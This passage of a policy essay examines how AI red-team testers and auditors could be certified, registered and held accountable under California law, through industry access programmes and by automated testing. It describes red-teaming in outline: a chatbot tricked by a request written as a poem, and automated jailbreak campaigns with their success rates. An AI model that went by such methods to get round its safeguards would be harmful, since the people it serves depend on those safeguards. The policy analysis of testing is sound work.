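SB 813 creates the higher tier of independent verification organisations, auditors that the state will designate if they demonstrate expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state to consider whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", but the state's Government Operations Agency decides what counts as sufficient. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's competence. Clients may pay these organisations, but not on terms that depend on the result. The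 law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

Neither law requires AI developers to have an audit, but SB 813 gives them a reason to want one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive. A developer may then prefer the auditor whose report would look best in court, and that auditor may not be the one most likely to find a flaw.

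Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The dates in the last column come from the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| | Deadline in the law | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| State publishes criteria for verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| State opens the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
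| Unregistered auditors may no longer sell or conduct covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The correct date for the register is December 2027, though Mondaq also gives May 2027 in one place. Auditors should therefore be able to register about 13 months before they have to.

### Auditing controls and testing systems

The bank's testers may not need to register. Both California laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether the bank followed its own safety procedures would be doing a covered audit if state law requires those procedures. Someone the bank hires to look for jailbreaks before release probably would not be, unless the test was part of assessing the bank's compliance.

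The boundary will sometimes be unclear. If state law required the bank to have a working safeguard, the best way to audit the safeguard might be to attack it. A tester could then need to register for one job but not for another that used the same prompts.

Checking controls and testing a system can also lead to opposite conclusions. The bank might have an excellent testing policy and complete records, but a chatbot that reveals account balances when the request is written as a poem. A good auditor of controls might never try such a request, but would notice missing records even if the chatbot resisted every attack. An earlier version of SB 813 was closer to testing. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have set standards for assessing AI systems themselves, including advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum.

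California may return to that idea. The executive order asked for recommendations on stronger laws, and the resulting report proposes requiring companies to undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Verification organisations would need a licence. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains. The recommendations are not binding and would need the legislature's approval.

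The state would license organisations rather than individuals, and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical expertise. The report also suggests considering whether state officials should assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer choose their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". Certifying individual testers does little to relieve this pressure, because a skilled tester may be just as worried about losing the next contract. Having the state assign auditors would reduce it, and random assignment would also make it easier to compare auditors' results fairly.

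### Specifying the test

A buyer can also set requirements for the job itself. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes specifications for top-tier AI security red teaming that would cover the testers' expertise, the size of the team, how long it works and what access it gets. The tests would be calibrated to the kind of attacker the system has to withstand. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours might need only a small team for a few days, while a model that a foreign government would want to steal would need far more.

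The proposal came from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and other organisations. They ranked it second for cost-effectiveness among ways to improve AI security, but it did not make their top ten for importance.

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations and that its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. RAND, a research organisation that employed several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check specifically for bias. That is a good precaution, but the ranking is still the opinion of a small group and does not show that specified tests find more flaws.

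One clear advantage of specifications over certificates is that the buyer can check whether the testers followed them. The bank can see from the contract and the logs whether four people worked for three weeks with access to the version it plans to release, but it cannot check their skill in the same way. Specifications and certificates therefore work best together, since a buyer whose specification demands "expert" testers needs some way to identify them.

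A badly written specification could also do harm. If it requires ten testers for four weeks, a firm might send two good ones and eight trainees. A rigid rule on access might require testers to attack only the finished product when an earlier version would reveal more. The bank would do better to specify a few things it has good reason to care about, and to require testers to report what they could not examine. For covered audits, AB 1405 requires auditors to describe anything within the scope that they did not assess, along with material gaps in their access or evidence.

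### When software does most of the testing

Certificates for individuals are based on the assumption that the individual does much of the work, which is becoming less true. In CREST's March 2026 research, 69% of cybersecurity providers were already using AI in their daily service. Some systems now do most of an AI red-teaming job. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes one that takes a goal in plain language, then chooses and runs the attacks. In a test on Meta's Llama Scout model, the system carried out 674 attacks in about three hours, with a success rate of about 85% and no human-written code.

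The system's own developers ran this case study, and they do not compare its results with a human team's on the same model. The success rate also doesn't measure what share of the model's flaws the system found. Nobody had planted flaws in Llama Scout, so nobody knows how many the system missed. A high rate may partly mean that the model was easy to attack.

Even so, the study suggests where people will still be needed. The system classified 232 of its findings as critical. Checking each one for five minutes would take a person more than 19 hours, over six times as long as the attacks took. Someone also had to choose the 68 goals. If nobody thought to test whether the bank's chatbot could reveal one customer's balance to another, the system could run perfectly and still miss that flaw.

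A personal certificate is more useful in such a job if the person finds flaws that the software misses. Suppose a good tester finds 50% of flaws alone, a weak one finds 20%, and the software finds 60%. If the software and the tester find flaws independently, the good tester and the software together find 80%, while the weak tester and the software find 68%. The gap between the testers shrinks from 30 percentage points to 12, and a certificate that perfectly separated them would be correspondingly less useful.

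But the software might already find everything the weak tester finds, and none of the additional flaws the good tester finds. The good tester would then raise the total to 90%, while the weak one would leave it at 60%. The gap would still be 30 points, and it would consist entirely of flaws the software cannot find. A certifier should therefore run the software on its exam first and give most of the marks for the flaws it misses.

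The exam should also test whether candidates can supervise automated testing software. Candidates could receive 50 findings that the software labelled critical, some wrongly, and a list of the goals it pursued, with an important one missing. They would have to correct the labels and identify the missing goal. Passing would demonstrate a skill that the software's output cannot replace and that an exam consisting only of manual attacks would not measure.

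The software needs its own assessment because a firm can replace it in an afternoon while its testers' certificates stay the same. The nuclear industry tests the procedure first and then the inspector, and that approach would work well here. An accreditor could run a specific version of the software on models with planted flaws and publish the detection rate for each kind of flaw. The testers' certificates would cover their ability to direct that software and check its findings, and the firm would be responsible for using an assessed version.

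## Renewal, misconduct and the costs of requiring a certificate

A certificate records what its holder could do on the day of the exam. A bank may hire that person two years later to attack a model that did not exist when they took it. Many certificates expire for this reason, but holders can often renew them without showing that they can still do the work.

### Credits, retakes and expiry dates

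| Certificate or test | Valid for | How to renew |
|---|---|---|
| OSAI | No expiry | No renewal needed |
| OSAI+ | 3 years | Study credits or the exam again |
| GIAC certificates | 4 years | 36 study credits or the exam again |
| SecAI+ | 3 years | Continuing education |
| Blind test for nuclear inspectors | 3 years | The test again |

OffSec lists OSAI as a certificate that never expires and OSAI+ as one that does, so a buyer who sees "OSAI" on a CV should ask when the holder passed.

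OffSec's handbook requires holders to earn 120 credits over three years to renew. They can earn all 120 from cybersecurity webinars, at one credit per hour. Holders must prove that they attended, but they can easily do so without paying attention. OffSec's own courses are a better check, because they count only if the holder completes 80% of the lab exercises.

GIAC asks for far fewer credits, about nine a year, and recommends earning them rather than retaking the exam. According to GIAC's *CPE Information*, courses from its affiliate SANS can supply all 36 credits and count towards as many as five certificates. One course could therefore extend five certificates, although it is unlikely to refresh the skills that all five cover.

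Cost also discourages retesting. A tester can keep an OffSec certificate current by paying $145 a year, or $435 over three years, and earning the required credits through free webinars. Retaking an exam for a new certificate costs $799, according to OffSec's handbook, so a tester who suspects that their skills have slipped has a strong reason to choose the webinars.

### Which method would notice outdated skills?

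Suppose a tester finds 80% of flaws when certified but only 50% two years later, because newer models resist the attacks the tester knows. Study credits would not reveal the decline. A good course on attacking newer models might bring the tester back to 80%, but the certifier could not tell from the credits whether it had.

Retaking the exam would reveal the decline only if the exam used current models. On the original models, the tester would still find 80% of the flaws and probably pass, but on current models, with a pass mark of 8 flaws out of 10, they would have about a 5% chance of passing. The retake may also come too late. If testers' skills become inadequate at random times during a three-year cycle, their certificates stay valid for another 18 months on average, or two years with a four-year cycle.

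A short practical test every three months would cut the average delay to about six weeks. As with the nuclear inspectors, one failed test would be weak evidence of a decline, so it would be fairer to require testers to find at least 28 of the 40 flaws in their latest four tests. A tester who consistently finds 80% of flaws would meet this requirement about 96% of the time, compared with about 1% for someone who found 50% all year. A tester whose rate dropped from 80% to 50% would have about a 70% chance of falling below the requirement after two tests at the lower rate.

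This would take about four hours a quarter at the pace of the researcher who looked for saboteurs among five models. The main expense would be making 40 new flawed models a year. The certifier would also have to work out why a tester's results had fallen. If everyone's detection rate dropped from 80% to 60% in the same quarter, the new flaws were probably harder to find. The bank would still want to know about the drop, because its own chatbot may have become harder to test in the same way.

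No issuer in the table tests its holders this often. A cheaper compromise would be to keep study credits but require one practical test a year on a recent model, with the date of the latest pass on the certificate. The bank could then decide how old a result it would accept.

### Skill and honesty

A tester who is excellent at finding flaws can still sell them to a thief. Exams give almost no protection against this, so certifiers rely on codes of conduct and the threat of withdrawing a certificate.

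In 2013 a committee of the US National Research Council examined whether cybersecurity should become a profession. *Approaches to Professionalization*, a chapter of its report, distinguishes codes of ethics that a certifier can enforce by revoking a certificate from codes that merely come with membership of a society. Participants in the committee's workshops gave no examples of ethical violations that had caused trouble, though some noted that security workers often hold positions of great trust.

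ISO/IEC 17024 requires certifying bodies to have procedures for complaints, appeals, suspension and withdrawal. These procedures work best against misconduct that someone notices. If a tester leaks a bank's customer data, the bank may well find out and complain. The bank is less likely to notice that a tester gave up after an hour and billed for a week, because the report may look the same as one from an honest tester who found nothing.

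The number of certificates a certifier withdraws is hard to interpret. If one certifier withdraws 20 in a year and another, with as many holders, withdraws none, the second may have more honest holders, or it may ignore complaints. Buyers could tell which if both published how many complaints they received, how many they investigated and how each case ended.

Withdrawal is also a weak punishment when the certificate is voluntary. The tester can keep working, and a client who never checks with the certifier won't know that the certificate was withdrawn.

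The National Academies point out that a code with narrow rules may also rule out legitimate offensive work. For example, a ban on producing harmful content would prevent AI testers from doing much of their job. A better code would require them to stay within the agreed scope, store dangerous outputs securely and share them only with people the client has approved. Strict rules on past conduct could also exclude "black hats", people who once broke computer-security laws and may now be good at defending systems. The committee expected this problem to shrink as the supply of other qualified people grew.

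### Conflicts of interest

An honest tester may still go easy on a client who might hire them again. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported on the launch of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which made this problem central to its plans. Its founders, who included academic researchers and the heads of AI auditing firms, planned a code of conduct and training courses, and eventually a certification programme.

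The association wanted auditors to answer to the public or a regulator instead of the company they examine, and to have no financial ties to that company. That is hard to reconcile with a market where companies pay for their own audits. A certifier could at least require testers to disclose other income from the client and forbid bonuses for favourable results.

Testers who keep their distance from the client can miss problems. Semafor describes an audit that Anthropic commissioned from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. To stay impartial, the auditors shared few details of their approach with Anthropic. After seeing the results, the company concluded that telling the auditors more in advance would have helped them find worrying behaviour. A code of conduct should therefore restrict financial or other influence over the findings, but let testers ask the developer technical questions.

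### Who gets access to restricted models

AI companies now have to decide which security professionals to trust. Models such as Claude refuse many requests that could help an attacker, and a penetration tester's legitimate requests often look the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both relax these restrictions for people and organisations they approve. Their approval covers cybersecurity work in general, including on systems that contain no AI.

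Anthropic accepts certificates, but usually as one of several kinds of evidence. Red Team Access, the middle of three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), covers authorised penetration testing and writing exploits, and is open only to organisations. A company's own red team must describe its security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also have members with offensive security certificates, or provide either public evidence of its work or a redacted internal test report. Government red teams have the same three options.

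Testing firms can qualify without any certified individuals, for instance through a CREST or CHECK accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Certificates matter most for small firms that lack such proof. These firms need at least two testers with offensive security certificates, as well as a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services and evidence of work from the past 12 months.

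Anthropic lists OffSec's OSCP, GIAC's GPEN and CREST Registered Tester as examples of certificates it accepts. All three are for conventional penetration testers, which suits the programme but doesn't show that a holder can test an AI system. The OSCP never expires, and Anthropic's guidance sets no maximum age for certificates, so one earned ten years ago might count, although a small firm's sample of work must be no more than a year old.

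Anthropic treats trustworthiness separately from these proofs of skill. Organisations applying for Red Team Access must attest that they have background checks and several security controls, such as company-controlled devices. Individuals can get only the lowest tier, Defense Access, for which they provide a government-issued photo ID and describe their work. Anthropic does not list a certificate among the requirements for individuals. In October, Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and an exam result would not change that.

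OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust checks, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely when it reviews applications to its Daybreak programme. Its guidance names no certificate, but OpenAI may ask about an organisation's "cybersecurity capabilities", and an applicant could presumably mention certificates there. The more permissive tier, Daybreak Red, is closed to individual applicants. Individuals applying for the other tier, Daybreak Blue, need a paid plan, a physical security key and a verified identity. The key makes it harder for a thief to use an approved tester's account, but it isn't evidence of the tester's skill.

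In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued for "clear, objective criteria" and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". A certificate is at least as objective as an identity check, but it takes much more time and money to get. Leaving certificates out of the criteria makes sense if the aim is to give legitimate defenders access quickly, but the company then learns less about whether an applicant is careful enough to use a powerful model safely.

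These programmes could come to have much the same effect as a licence, although no government runs them, because testers who can't use the best models will struggle to compete with those who can. Yet applicants may have fewer protections than people applying for an accredited certificate. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. When OpenAI removed some individuals' access because of its own technical error, it apologised and told them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access.

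### What a compulsory certificate would cost

Access programmes affect some of a tester's tools, but a law or industry rule requiring a certificate could stop people from testing at all, including some who are good at it.

Suppose the law required testers to pass the exam from the earlier example, which passed 255 of 300 competent candidates and 105 of 700 others. Suppose also that competent testers find 70% of serious flaws and the others find 40%. If each of the 1,000 candidates tests one system with one serious flaw, they find 490 flaws. After the rule takes effect, only the 360 certified testers can work, and they find about 220. They find 61% of the flaws in the systems they test, up from 49% for the whole group, but 640 systems go untested. To find 490 flaws, the certified testers would have to test 800 systems, an average of more than two each.

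The example understates the case for certification, because a poor test can be worse than none if it persuades the bank to release a dangerous chatbot. The supply of testers could also recover. The National Academies' *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity* describes professional requirements as both a "funnel" that restricts entry and a "magnet" that attracts people by making a career more visible and respected. It also warns of a "sieve", through which people who moved into security from other jobs leave when they face new requirements.

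Requiring a certificate could especially deter self-taught testers. The committee wrote that some of the most effective security workers learned informally, and that rigid screening could exclude creative people when they were most needed. AI testing depends even more on outsiders, since a poet or a nurse may think of an attack that no security course covers. Such a person might spend a weekend testing a chatbot but be unwilling to pay for an exam about networks first.

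Employers may also rely too heavily on a compulsory certificate, because everyone they interview will have one. The committee called this the risk of false certainty. If the bank used to ask applicants to attack a practice chatbot, and stops once the law requires them all to be certified, it may hire worse testers than before.

It also distinguished two ways standards can fall behind. One is obsolescence, where the content is out of date by the time people agree on it. The other is ossification, where people stop learning because the standard doesn't reward them for going further. A compulsory exam makes ossification more likely. For example, if a compulsory exam covers text chatbots and most clients start using voice assistants, testers have to keep up with both, whereas under a voluntary scheme they could ignore the exam and learn about voice.

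Finally, if a certificate is compulsory, testers must keep paying its issuer to stay in the job. At OffSec's current fee, 10,000 holders would pay $1.45 million a year for maintenance alone. The issuer would have little financial reason to make renewal cheaper and good reason to lobby against accepting alternatives. The National Academies list establishing a monopoly among the historical goals of professions. A government could limit the problem by approving several issuers, though they might then compete by making their exams easier.

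### What it might achieve

The best argument for a compulsory certificate is that it would set a minimum standard for all testers. Evidence from other occupations suggests that this can work, but that raising the standard further may not. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied the introduction of licences for midwives in the United States between 1900 and 1940 and found that requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers. In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) used the dental health of new US Air Force recruits to compare states with strict and lenient licensing rules for dentists. They found that stricter rules raised prices but did not improve dental health.

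These results are compatible. All the states in the first study already licensed dentists, so it measured the effect of tightening an existing rule, while the midwifery laws introduced a new one. AI testing looks more like midwifery before those laws, because anyone can offer to do it. But doctors in 1900 already knew that clean hands and instruments saved mothers' lives, so the authorities had something useful to require. There is much less evidence about which practices make an AI tester effective.

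Certificates can also help buyers who can't judge a tester themselves. The National Academies consider them especially useful to small organisations with no hiring manager who knows security in depth. A hospital with three IT staff may have no better way to choose between two testers. That doesn't mean the law should require a certificate, since the hospital can ask for one anyway, and a bank with a large security team can use a better method.

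The argument from misconduct is stronger. If a tester steals from one client, losing a voluntary certificate may not keep them away from the next, whereas losing a compulsory one would make further work illegal. This is a reason to require registration and to remove dishonest people from the register, but not to require an exam. Singapore's licences for penetration-testing firms are close to this model, because they focus on whether applicants are fit and proper.

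Buyers can get some of the benefit while excluding fewer people if they accept a certificate as one of several proofs of skill, as Anthropic does for in-house red teams. The bank could accept a certificate, a published discovery or a good result on its own practice chatbot. A self-taught tester who can't afford exams could then still be hired, and the bank would have some evidence of skill for everyone it hires.

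### The 2013 criteria applied to AI testers

The National Academies committee thought it was too early to license cybersecurity workers, at least broadly. It compared them with civil engineers, who can say with some certainty that a bridge will stand under stated conditions. Security workers had no such knowledge, and they also faced human opponents who adapt. AI testers in 2026 are in the same position, so after 20 attacks fail, they cannot say with an engineer's confidence that the next one will fail too.

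The committee found a compelling and widely agreed case for professionalising only one part of the field, digital forensics for use in court, where law and procedure define the work fairly narrowly. Even there, one federal organisation wanted all its forensic experts certified so that courts would find them more credible, while another discouraged certification because a capable expert might fail an exam and a lawyer could use that failure to attack their testimony. AI testers may face the same problem in California, where courts will be able to consider some AI audits as evidence.

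The committee recommended professionalising an occupation only when it is well defined and stable, its workers have shown deficiencies that professionalisation could remedy, and the benefits exceed the costs. It divided the first condition into several parts, and an occupation does not have to meet all of them.

AI testing partly meets the requirement for stable knowledge. The committee allowed for change as long as a core stays the same. For AI testers, that core might include deciding how often to repeat an attack, isolating a test environment, and recording a finding so that someone else can reproduce it. A list of working jailbreaks would be out of date within months. A certificate limited to the core would stay current for longer, but it would leave out much of what makes a tester effective this year.

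The roles are much less settled, since practitioners still disagree about what red teaming is for and software is taking over part of the work. A certifier could avoid the disagreement by choosing a narrow task, such as running hacking tests in a sealed environment, but the committee thought that a single role was too small a basis for a profession and a whole field too large. Career ladders are also hard to define when one team member writes jailbreaks and another judges answers about pathogens, because the two are unlikely to need the same promotions or exams.

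Agreement on ethics is probably easier to reach, because penetration testers already have rules about permission and confidentiality. The algorithmic auditors' association planned to write a code for its field. In September 2025, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* also promised a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics for AI assurance, which involves checking AI systems and reporting whether they can be trusted. The plan included a skills framework on which a professional certification scheme could later build. It makes sense to start with the framework, because certifiers need to know which skills to examine.

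The second condition requires credible evidence of each deficiency and a convincing argument that the proposed measure would fix it. The attacks on real companies during tests in 2026 are good evidence that some tests had inadequate containment. A certificate might help if the people involved had not known how to check that a network was sealed. It would help much less against the time pressure Irregular cited or the misunderstanding Anthropic cited. Rules about schedules and responsibilities may be a better remedy for those problems.

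It is uncertain even whether many AI testers miss serious flaws, which is the more basic worry. The experiments with hidden behaviours in models mostly measured automated agents or small groups of researchers, not a typical sample of professional testers. Certifiers could find out by asking a few hundred professional testers to look for the same planted flaws. If almost all of them did well, a compulsory exam would bring little improvement.

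Nobody yet knows whether the benefits of requiring a certificate would exceed the costs, because both depend on how much better certified testers are and how many good testers the rule would exclude. A large buyer of tests could estimate both before a government made certification compulsory. For example, a government department that commissions 400 AI tests a year could require certified testers for a randomly chosen half and open the rest to anyone. It could then compare the two halves by the number of bids, the prices, and the flaws that the first testers missed but a blind retest found.
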